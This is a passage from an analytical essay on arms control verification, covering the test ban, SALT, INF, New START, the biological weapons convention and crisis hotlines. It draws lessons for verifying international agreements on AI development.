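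Another explanation is that governments avoid arms control because they want superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that a government seeking superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so it should welcome a deal that preserves its lead. However, the weaker side must also agree. In the model, the stronger side can secure that agreement by offering a better share of whatever they are disputing, but real governments may have nothing suitable to offer. When the two superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union objected to inspections, but it also had fewer weapons, and a freeze would have kept it behind. The trade-off explains much of the record, though not every refusal.

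### Technologies that look the same in civilian hands

The interwar contrast between ships and aircraft suggests that the technology itself affects how much a state must reveal to prove compliance. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) develops this idea with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who examines it can also learn about much else.

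Low distinguishability means that the monitor needs a closer look, and high integration means that a closer look gives more away. The two measures yield four combinations:

| | Few, separate uses | Many uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft, artillery |
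| Military use hard to recognise | Intrusive inspections of a narrow activity: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. The American pharmaceutical industry opposed an attempt to add verification to the convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

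Satellites are a useful test because civilian spacecraft became harder to tell from weapons. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create an "unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

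Nuclear technology shows why integration matters separately. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so outsiders cannot tell its purpose without going inside. But an inspector at the plant learns little about tanks, aircraft or ships. West German officials complained in 1967 that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw an advantage in showing Moscow through inspections that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

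The pattern fits the theory well, though Vaynman and Volpe coded the technologies themselves and some categories contain very few cases. Superpower relations were also deteriorating during part of the anti-satellite talks, which could explain why those talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe respond that the two governments signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, in June 1979, while the parallel anti-satellite talks produced no agreement.

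### Model weights, data centres and test results

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They think a military AI system will look much like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. They expect states to refuse such inspections because so many other weapons and products will depend on the same technology, and they call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable". But they did not test their theory on this kind of technology. Their data excludes enabling technologies such as electricity and microprocessors, which merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

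It also treats AI as a single thing, although a government could offer several kinds of proof that it was keeping an agreement. Neither Coe and Vaynman nor Vaynman and Volpe compare these kinds of proof, so the comparison below is an inference from their reasoning.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Handing them over for examination would give the rival the capability itself. This is worse than revealing the locations of military bases, which gives the rival a list of targets, because the rival could use the weights the same day. A copy is also easy to move, so a state could break, with little warning, a promise about where or how it runs a model. In the formal model's terms, L is high and unaided detection is poor.

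*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few monitored locations. This would at least avoid giving the weights away, but the monitors would still need substantial access, and the security would have to withstand the developer's own staff. A short list of the places that hold a country's best models would also be useful to a saboteur.

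The largest data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, news reports and suppliers' records among the ways to find undeclared ones, though well-hidden sites, such as those underwater, might escape detection. A limit on the number or size of large data centres might need few inspections, as the naval treaties did. A limit on what the computers inside may do is more like the failed attempt to limit air forces, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look the same from above as one that trains a harmless model.

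Governments could avoid this problem by restricting all very large data centres, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked compliance without inspectors. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous, and the same objection applies to restricting data centres.

If inspectors do have to go inside, the danger to the inspected state depends largely on what else is in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, as Coe and Vaynman's reasoning would suggest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering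 with the monitoring equipment. Special hardware might even ensure that only a short statement of compliance leaves the building, though *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that it could not verify compliance at secret facilities elsewhere.

A test result is the easiest proof to provide and to fake, because the developer could have tested a weaker model or left the dangerous one out. A statement that a model scored below an agreed threshold therefore does little on its own to raise the chance of detecting a violation. To check the result, a foreign government would want to choose the questions, watch the test or run the model itself. Each step would make the result more convincing, but would also teach that government more about what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. A country that was behind would have a further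 reason to refuse, since a verified low score would show rivals and allies how far behind it was, much as an inspection of Britain's depots would have done in 1932.

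## When did arms control rivals exchange data and agree on measurable limits?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the trade-off between transparency and security throughout the Cold War, yet they signed several treaties limiting their weapons. Some of these treaties required them to share data they had always kept secret. Four conditions help explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed: whether the two sides could measure the limit, whether each could check it without the other's help, what other secrets inspectors would have seen, and what each side stood to gain.

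The closest precedent for a shared AI threshold is a limit on the size of nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the limit in 1974 and spent much of the next 16 years arguing about how to measure the size of a test.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) banned underground weapon tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

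Verification had little influence on the choice of a 150-kiloton limit for nuclear tests, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993) in *The Politics of Verification*. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. In Moscow, President Nixon proposed 100, but before the Soviets could answer, his secretary of state raised it to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it hardly constrained American weapons work. The limit did not take effect until March 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the permitted yield, assuming that the Soviets were doing the same.

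An explosion of this size shows up on seismographs around the world. Detecting it and telling it from an earthquake is easy, but estimating its yield has been "remarkably contentious", according to the conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*. Seismologists measure the magnitude M of the waves and work out the yield q from a formula:

M = A + B log q + bias

Analysts derive A and B from past explosions of known yield, and the bias term corrects for differences in the rock. American analysts had taken A and B from French tests in the Sahara and their own in Nevada, where hot rock deep under the test site absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same explosion produces stronger waves there. The Americans had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska,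 and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect, US Air Force estimates for some Soviet tests were well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. If the geology doubled the estimate, for example, a lawful 150-kiloton test would be estimated at 300 kilotons. Because the seismic scale is logarithmic, removing half the bias would divide that estimate by about 1.4, leaving it at 212 kilotons, still above the limit.

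The Reagan administration later repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that even the partial correction was too generous, that Carter had adopted it to avoid challenging Moscow, and that it had made violations look like compliance on paper. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the charges of cheating came from failing to allow properly for the geology.

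The evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, and that about as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods. Van der Vink directed that study, and he and Paine clearly wanted a complete test ban, so their article does not independently support the study's findings. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, had also concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

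### How wrong could a measurement be?

Even with the right correction, any single estimate could be wrong. Officials described the American method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, although Defence Department witnesses told Congress that, given this uncertainty, a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. If the errors were independent, two 300-kiloton tests would have had about a one in 1,600 chance of both appearing legal.

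The doubters had a stronger case on small violations. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would be measured at 150 kilotons or less about one time in five, while a lawful test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would be measured too high about half the time. No single reading could therefore settle whether a country had slightly exceeded the limit. An understanding accompanying the treaty made some allowance for this by accepting one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

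Seismologists could have reduced the random error by combining estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 1.5. But combining methods does not remove the bias. To do that, the Americans needed to know the true yields of some explosions at the Soviet sites.

The treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. A 1976 American government text, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, noted that neither had ever given the other data about its nuclear test programme. The data would have made measurements of Soviet tests more accurate, but the exchange was due only on ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure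 those tests well enough.

The data might not have ended the argument anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the original terms gave neither side a way to check the other's declared yields. A government that understated the yields of its two calibration tests would have made all its later tests look smaller too.

### The 1988 experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. The administration claimed the estimate was accurate to within about 30%. According to the congressional study, seismic methods could be about as accurate if they were calibrated for the Soviet site.

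Van der Vink and Paine suspect that officials liked CORRTEX partly because it would be useless for policing a complete test ban, since nobody can lay a cable beside a secret explosion. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government did see this as a virtue. CORRTEX still had one clear advantage over the original arrangement, because it let each side measure the other's explosions itself.

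In 1987, scientists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. They decided to compare their methods on two real explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring each. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first time the two countries' weapons scientists worked together. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of measuring equipment to the Soviet site, according to the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

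Both sides still treated each other as rivals. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an American who took part in the negotiations recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the Soviet visitors caused tension among the workers in Nevada. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever* recounts that Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, worried that the American bomb would fizzle while seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched in the control room.

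The bomb exploded as planned on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, according to a Washington Post report cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviets measured 140 kilotons using the distant seismic stations that American officials had dismissed as unreliable. An American ambassador said the yield had clearly been below the limit. He may well have been right, because the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by less than its stated margin of error. But for years his government had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

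In 1990 the two governments added a long protocol covering matters the original had left open. For example, it counts explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second of each other as a single test, and adds their yields together. If one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with cables, seismic stations or both. If the planned test was above 35 kilotons, the other country could inspect the site. Inspectors could take rock samples and measure the outside of the canister that held the bomb, from which they could learn a good deal about the size of the explosion but little about the weapon's design.

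The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used its new rights on a Soviet explosion.

For 14 years, both governments had the same limit and, according to the best evidence, kept to it. Accusations arose anyway because the American estimates depended on a formula that the United States had chosen alone, with secret values for A and B. The dispute ended once there were methods that each side could use on the other's territory and an accepted margin of error. An agreed threshold for AI models would need both, and they would be harder to establish. A test score, like a seismic magnitude, is fairly easy to obtain, but AI has no equivalent of the explosions of known yield that would show how much danger a given score represents.

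### Counting silos

The 1964 freeze proposal would have covered the characteristics of missiles as well as their number, so checking it would have required access to factories and bases. It failed after the Soviets objected to inspections. SALT I, the first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range missiles, was reached in 1972 without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to monitor the other independently.

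Two other things had changed. SALT I mainly counted launchers, such as silos, which are large, fixed and easier for satellites to count than the missiles a factory has built. The Soviet Union had also caught up, and by 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Better satellites made it possible to check the agreement, but they do not explain on their own why Moscow wanted it.

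Even then, the Soviet side was reluctant to supply figures for its own forces, and the negotiators worked largely from American estimates. *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the talks, describes how a Soviet general took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation. The secrecy was meant to keep information from those civilians, but it also had some value against the Americans, because correcting their figures would have shown them where their intelligence was wrong.

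The Soviets dropped their resistance to sharing data in SALT II, and the two governments drew up an agreed list of their launchers. In *Endgame* (1979), Strobe Talbott reports that the chief Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart that he had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. American intelligence learned little new from the figures, but they gave both governments the same starting point for any later argument about who had broken the limit, which the test ban had lacked.

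### Watching one factory gate

Verifying the INF Treaty of 1987 required more than satellites. The treaty eliminated US and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, which were smaller than intercontinental missiles and travelled on mobile launchers, so they could move unnoticed at night. Inspectors had to watch them being destroyed and make sure that nobody built more.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, broke down over how much inspectors would see. The United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviets refused because inspectors in their missile plants could have learned about weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies. The CIA recommended doing without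 inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans narrowed their request to permanent access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations. The Americans accepted this because a few hidden missiles would have mattered less to them than the information unrestricted inspections would have given away.

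The new procedures coincided with the rule of Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and whose government decided that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would weaken it. Under his predecessors, a well-placed sensor might have achieved nothing. But goodwill alone would not have been enough. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled what to ban.

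### What New START lost first

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total each, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Satellites could do much of the launcher counting but could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose, so the two sides exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, and sent inspectors to check. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads under covers that hid their design.

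Before the pandemic, the two sides made 18 such visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. They could also raise complaints in a standing commission, which Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator, calls an "all-important mechanism". TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* reports that the visits stopped during the pandemic and never resumed.

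In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, claiming that American and NATO support for Ukraine made it impossible to allow inspections of its nuclear sites (Breaking Defense, 2026). But President Putin promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits, and the Biden administration also kept to them while taking some countermeasures. Refusing inspections while keeping the limits makes sense if Russia's main objection was to letting the enemy in during a war.

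In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Hours later, Trump called for a new treaty and said the old one was "badly negotiated" and was being "grossly violated", DW reports. Without inspections, neither government had a good way to settle a dispute about warheads. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, warns that without the information inspections provide, each side may plan for the worst.

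### A ban without a number

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 sets no measurable limit and has no inspectors. It forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a fermenter full of bacteria is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian. Western governments had suspicions but understood the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Satellites would have helped little, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory from above.

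President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. They exchanged visits to non-military sites, and Russian teams went to premises belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. But the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. The Russian defence ministry's biological laboratories remained closed to the other two countries.

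A wider group of countries spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol to the convention. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The objection about business secrets described the problem fairly, though it may sound like a favour to the drug industry, whose opposition in the 1990s is well documented. Inspectors would have needed to see much of the inside of a company's plant to judge its purpose, and might still have been wrong. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it had no biological arsenal to trade for a better deal.

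### Are such agreements worth anything?

Sceptics think the successes are mostly illusory. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states need arms control only when they might fight each other, but that the ambitions and fears that might lead them to fight also prevent them from agreeing on anything important. On this view, rivals sign treaties that limit what neither side much wanted to do anyway.

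The cases can be compared on the four conditions:

| | Could they measure the limit? | Could each check alone? | What else would inspectors see? | What did each side gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test limit, 1974–1990 | Yes, once they agreed on methods | Only roughly | Little beyond the test site | Little, since large tests came first |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Launchers yes, missile quality hardly | No | Factories and bases | The United States would have kept its lead |
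| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Yes | No inspections | A cap on a costly race |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, the limit was zero | No | Little, after the 1980s redesign | Removal of missiles that each feared |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Yes | Launchers yes, warheads no | Little in peacetime, more in a war | Predictable forces |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Company and military secrets | Moscow gained most by cheating |

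Gray's argument fits the test ban well. Both countries finished their biggest tests before the limit applied, and by the time they agreed on how to measure the explosions, they had little use for ones that large. The argument fits the biological convention even better, because one of the states with the most to hide signed the convention and violated it on a vast scale.

Gray's argument fits SALT I less well. President Nixon signed that agreement in Moscow in May 1972, a few weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, where Soviet ships unloaded. The two governments were arming opposite sides in a war, but both wanted to avoid paying for an unlimited number of missiles. The INF Treaty is harder for Gray to dismiss as trivial, because the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. It is a weaker example of cooperation between rivals because the Soviet Union had partly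 stopped behaving like one by then, but in 1987 the two sides still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and did not trust each other enough to do without inspectors.

Better relations helped produce the INF Treaty, and it ended after they worsened. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, but the treaty's numerical limits held for three more years while Ukraine was using American weapons against Russian soldiers. Rivals with opposed aims can still make useful agreements, but only about things that both sides can count and that neither needs to exceed. Their opposed aims also make the exchange of information more likely to break down than the limits it supports.

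## Do hotlines and warning agreements work in a crisis?

Governments can spend years arguing about how to measure compliance with an arms treaty, but in a crisis they may have only minutes to communicate. If a government wants to tell its rival that a missile launch was an accident, its message has to reach someone with the authority to act on it and be understood. The rival must also believe it, knowing that a government planning an attack might send the same message.

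### The hotline of 1963

The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how much the leaders needed one. The two sides chose teleprinters over a telephone because a phone call risked lost tempers, hasty decisions and bad translations.

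In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep their end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to their head of government. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each leader's original words reached the other side.

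The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of their hotline on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, including the Soviet allies Egypt and Syria. By 10 June, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had exchanged 20 messages, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Hotline messages arrived quickly, but not instantly. Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that one of Kosygin's messages on 8 June took 27 minutes to get from the Soviet machine to the American one. Johnson had a rough translation 16 minutes later, and the official translation took another two hours. A more urgent message on 10 June reached him within 17 minutes of leaving Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

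Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalls in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the hotline machine, because they wanted to be sure they were reaching him. Johnson's first message began "Comrade Kosygin", because the American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, and the Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

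On 6 June the rest of the Soviet government could not keep up with messages on the hotline. Johnson proposed a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire alone, although Washington would probably have accepted a withdrawal as well. Thompson blamed a Soviet communications problem. Simon and Simon add that Moscow had authorised the ceasefire alone as a fallback, after a deputy foreign minister called New York on an open line to speed things up.

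### Why Kosygin could believe Johnson

On 8 June, Israeli planes and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Johnson sent aircraft to the scene and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Thompson said the message made a big impression on the Soviets, who passed the information on to Egypt.

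Kosygin could check some of Johnson's claims because Soviet vessels were watching the American fleet. Two days earlier, Johnson had complained about Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel, and had pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its ships' crews, who had seen no American planes taking part, and the Soviet press stopped making the charge. But Simon and Simon note that Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats kept denying an accusation that Moscow had dropped.

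On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure the word "military" was there. Johnson's advisers could not tell whether the Soviets meant the threat or were testing him.

Johnson sent a calm reply. He also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean after his CIA director, Richard Helms, pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately (Saunders, *Memorandum for the Record*). Because the Soviets could see the ships move, the turn was a more credible signal than a message, which anyone can type. The fighting died down later that day.

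Simon and Simon consider the hotline's record in 1967 mixed. Neither leader used it in the weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. They suspect that the Soviets drafted Kosygin's first message in advance to buy time for the Arab armies. The message lacked urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours. This evidence is circumstantial, and they concede that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread.

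They also think speed has a drawback. On 10 June, a KGB officer arranged to have lunch with an American official to gauge how Washington would react if the Soviets intervened. By the time the two met, the leaders had already exchanged the important messages.

### Promising to report accidents

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The two governments would use the hotline for messages that needed prompt clarification, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

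This defined what counts as an incident, but only for the most serious cases. The government that had the accident also judged whether it had risked causing a war, so that government could keep a near miss to itself by deciding there had been no such risk.

The 1971 agreement was firmer about missile tests, requiring each side to announce in advance any launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) explains that this and other early agreements covered only some launches of long-range missiles, a gap the 1988 agreement was meant to close. Notice of a test is easier to believe than an explanation after an accident, because the recipient can watch whether the missile goes where the sender said it would.

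### Signals between ships

A threatening manoeuvre at sea can end in a collision before anyone in either capital hears about it. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other for years when their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The agreement gave captains special signals to tell nearby ships what they were doing, such as oceanographic work or towing survey equipment. Crews sent these messages directly to each other, and the captain who received one could often see whether it was true.

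The two navies also promised to generally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. They sent complaints through the naval attachés in each other's capitals and met once a year to discuss them. In 1973 they added a ban on simulated attacks against non-military ships, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

The yearly reviews were discreet. The US Navy stamped its papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promise to punish him. The Americans learned little from the admission, since they had complained about the flight themselves, and it would not appear in a newspaper. Both sides had witnessed the events they were discussing, so they could be open with each other at little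 risk to their security.

Pedrozo (2012), a specialist in the law of the sea, partly credits the agreement for improved relations between the US and Soviet navies but acknowledges problems. In April 1980, the United States accused the Soviets of six violations in eight days while an American ship was observing their exercises in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). A postponement would have delayed the meeting when the navies had more than usual to discuss.

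The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. At the June 2016 review, American officers objected to Russian planes flying close to U.S. ships, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, but the two navies met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

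### Centres for routine messages

Leaders rarely use a hotline, so their officials get little practice with it. By contrast, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, exchange routine messages. Members of Congress first proposed such a centre in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

The United States and the Soviet Union had different reasons for wanting to reduce the risk of war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the Americans worried about misreading the other side's actions, or about a third party drawing them into a nuclear war. The Soviets worried more about a direct conflict with an increasingly powerful United States.

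TIME reports that the American centre, in the State Department, has had a direct line to the Russian armed forces since 1988 and has received thousands of notifications. Many of these concern planned missile launches or other matters covered by treaties. The staff therefore know that the line works and what a normal message looks like, so they can more easily recognise an unusual one.

In November 2024 Russia used this channel to tell the United States, with very little notice, that it was about to fire a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The United States was arming Ukraine at the time, but neither government would have gained if American officers had mistaken the missile for the start of a nuclear attack.

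### The notice that Norway sent

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that three scientific rockets would go up from an island off northern Norway, on any suitable morning between 15 January and 10 February. It asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said no reply was necessary.

When the largest of the Norwegian rockets was launched on 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators thought it might be an American missile fired from a submarine. The warning system's crew did not know about the launch, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (2022).

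The message had reached the Russian state, but either it was not in a useful form or it did not reach the people on duty. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reproduces the letter on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), and suggests that officials may have lost it, or may have registered it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than any of the more than 600 previously launched from the site.

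Podvig's second explanation fits the way Norway wrote the letter. Its main purpose was to tell ships where debris would fall, and it did not mention that the rocket was unusually large. A reader could have inferred the rocket's size from the coordinates, which put the last stage's expected landing point about 1,800 kilometres north of the launch site, but a clerk used to routine notices had no reason to calculate that distance. Asking the Russian early-warning command to acknowledge the letter would have guarded against both failures.

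Officials and analysts disagree about how dangerous the alarm was. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, claimed to have used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects these accounts and more sceptical ones. Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten.

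Podvig's account is more convincing than the dramatic ones. He says Russian forces would not launch in response to a single missile and would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Yeltsin also had a motive to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya was making his army look weak. But Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, thinks the alert did reach the briefcase and that officers cancelled it within minutes.

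### Watching the clocks together

Four years later, both militaries worried about the Y2K problem. Many old computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. If this error disrupted an early-warning system, its operators might see missiles that did not exist or see nothing at all.

American and Russian officers sat side by side at an air force base in Colorado around New Year 2000. They monitored data from American warning systems and had telephone lines to Moscow. During the watch, the Americans detected short-range missiles that Russia had fired in Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for an attack on the United States.

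In terms of Kydd's game, neither side could gain by exploiting the other's cooperation. A false alarm in Moscow would have endangered Washington too, and both sides knew exactly when the danger would be greatest. Russian officers were also in the room, so the Russians did not have to rely on an American account of events.

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but it never opened. Officials argued about taxes and liability for accidents during construction, and relations later deteriorated over American missile defences. A deadline like the one in 1999 would have made such disputes easier to settle. Without one, each government could put off the centre for another year with no visible consequence.

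### Why China did not pick up

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island without permission. For hours, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls, although a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998.

A working phone line is of little use if the person who answers has no authority to say anything. Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to agree on a position, and the leaders may have been relying on their own military's account of events. China released the American crew after 11 days, when the US ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the Chinese pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. It helped that the two governments interpreted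 the letter differently, with Beijing presenting it as an apology and Washington denying that it was one.

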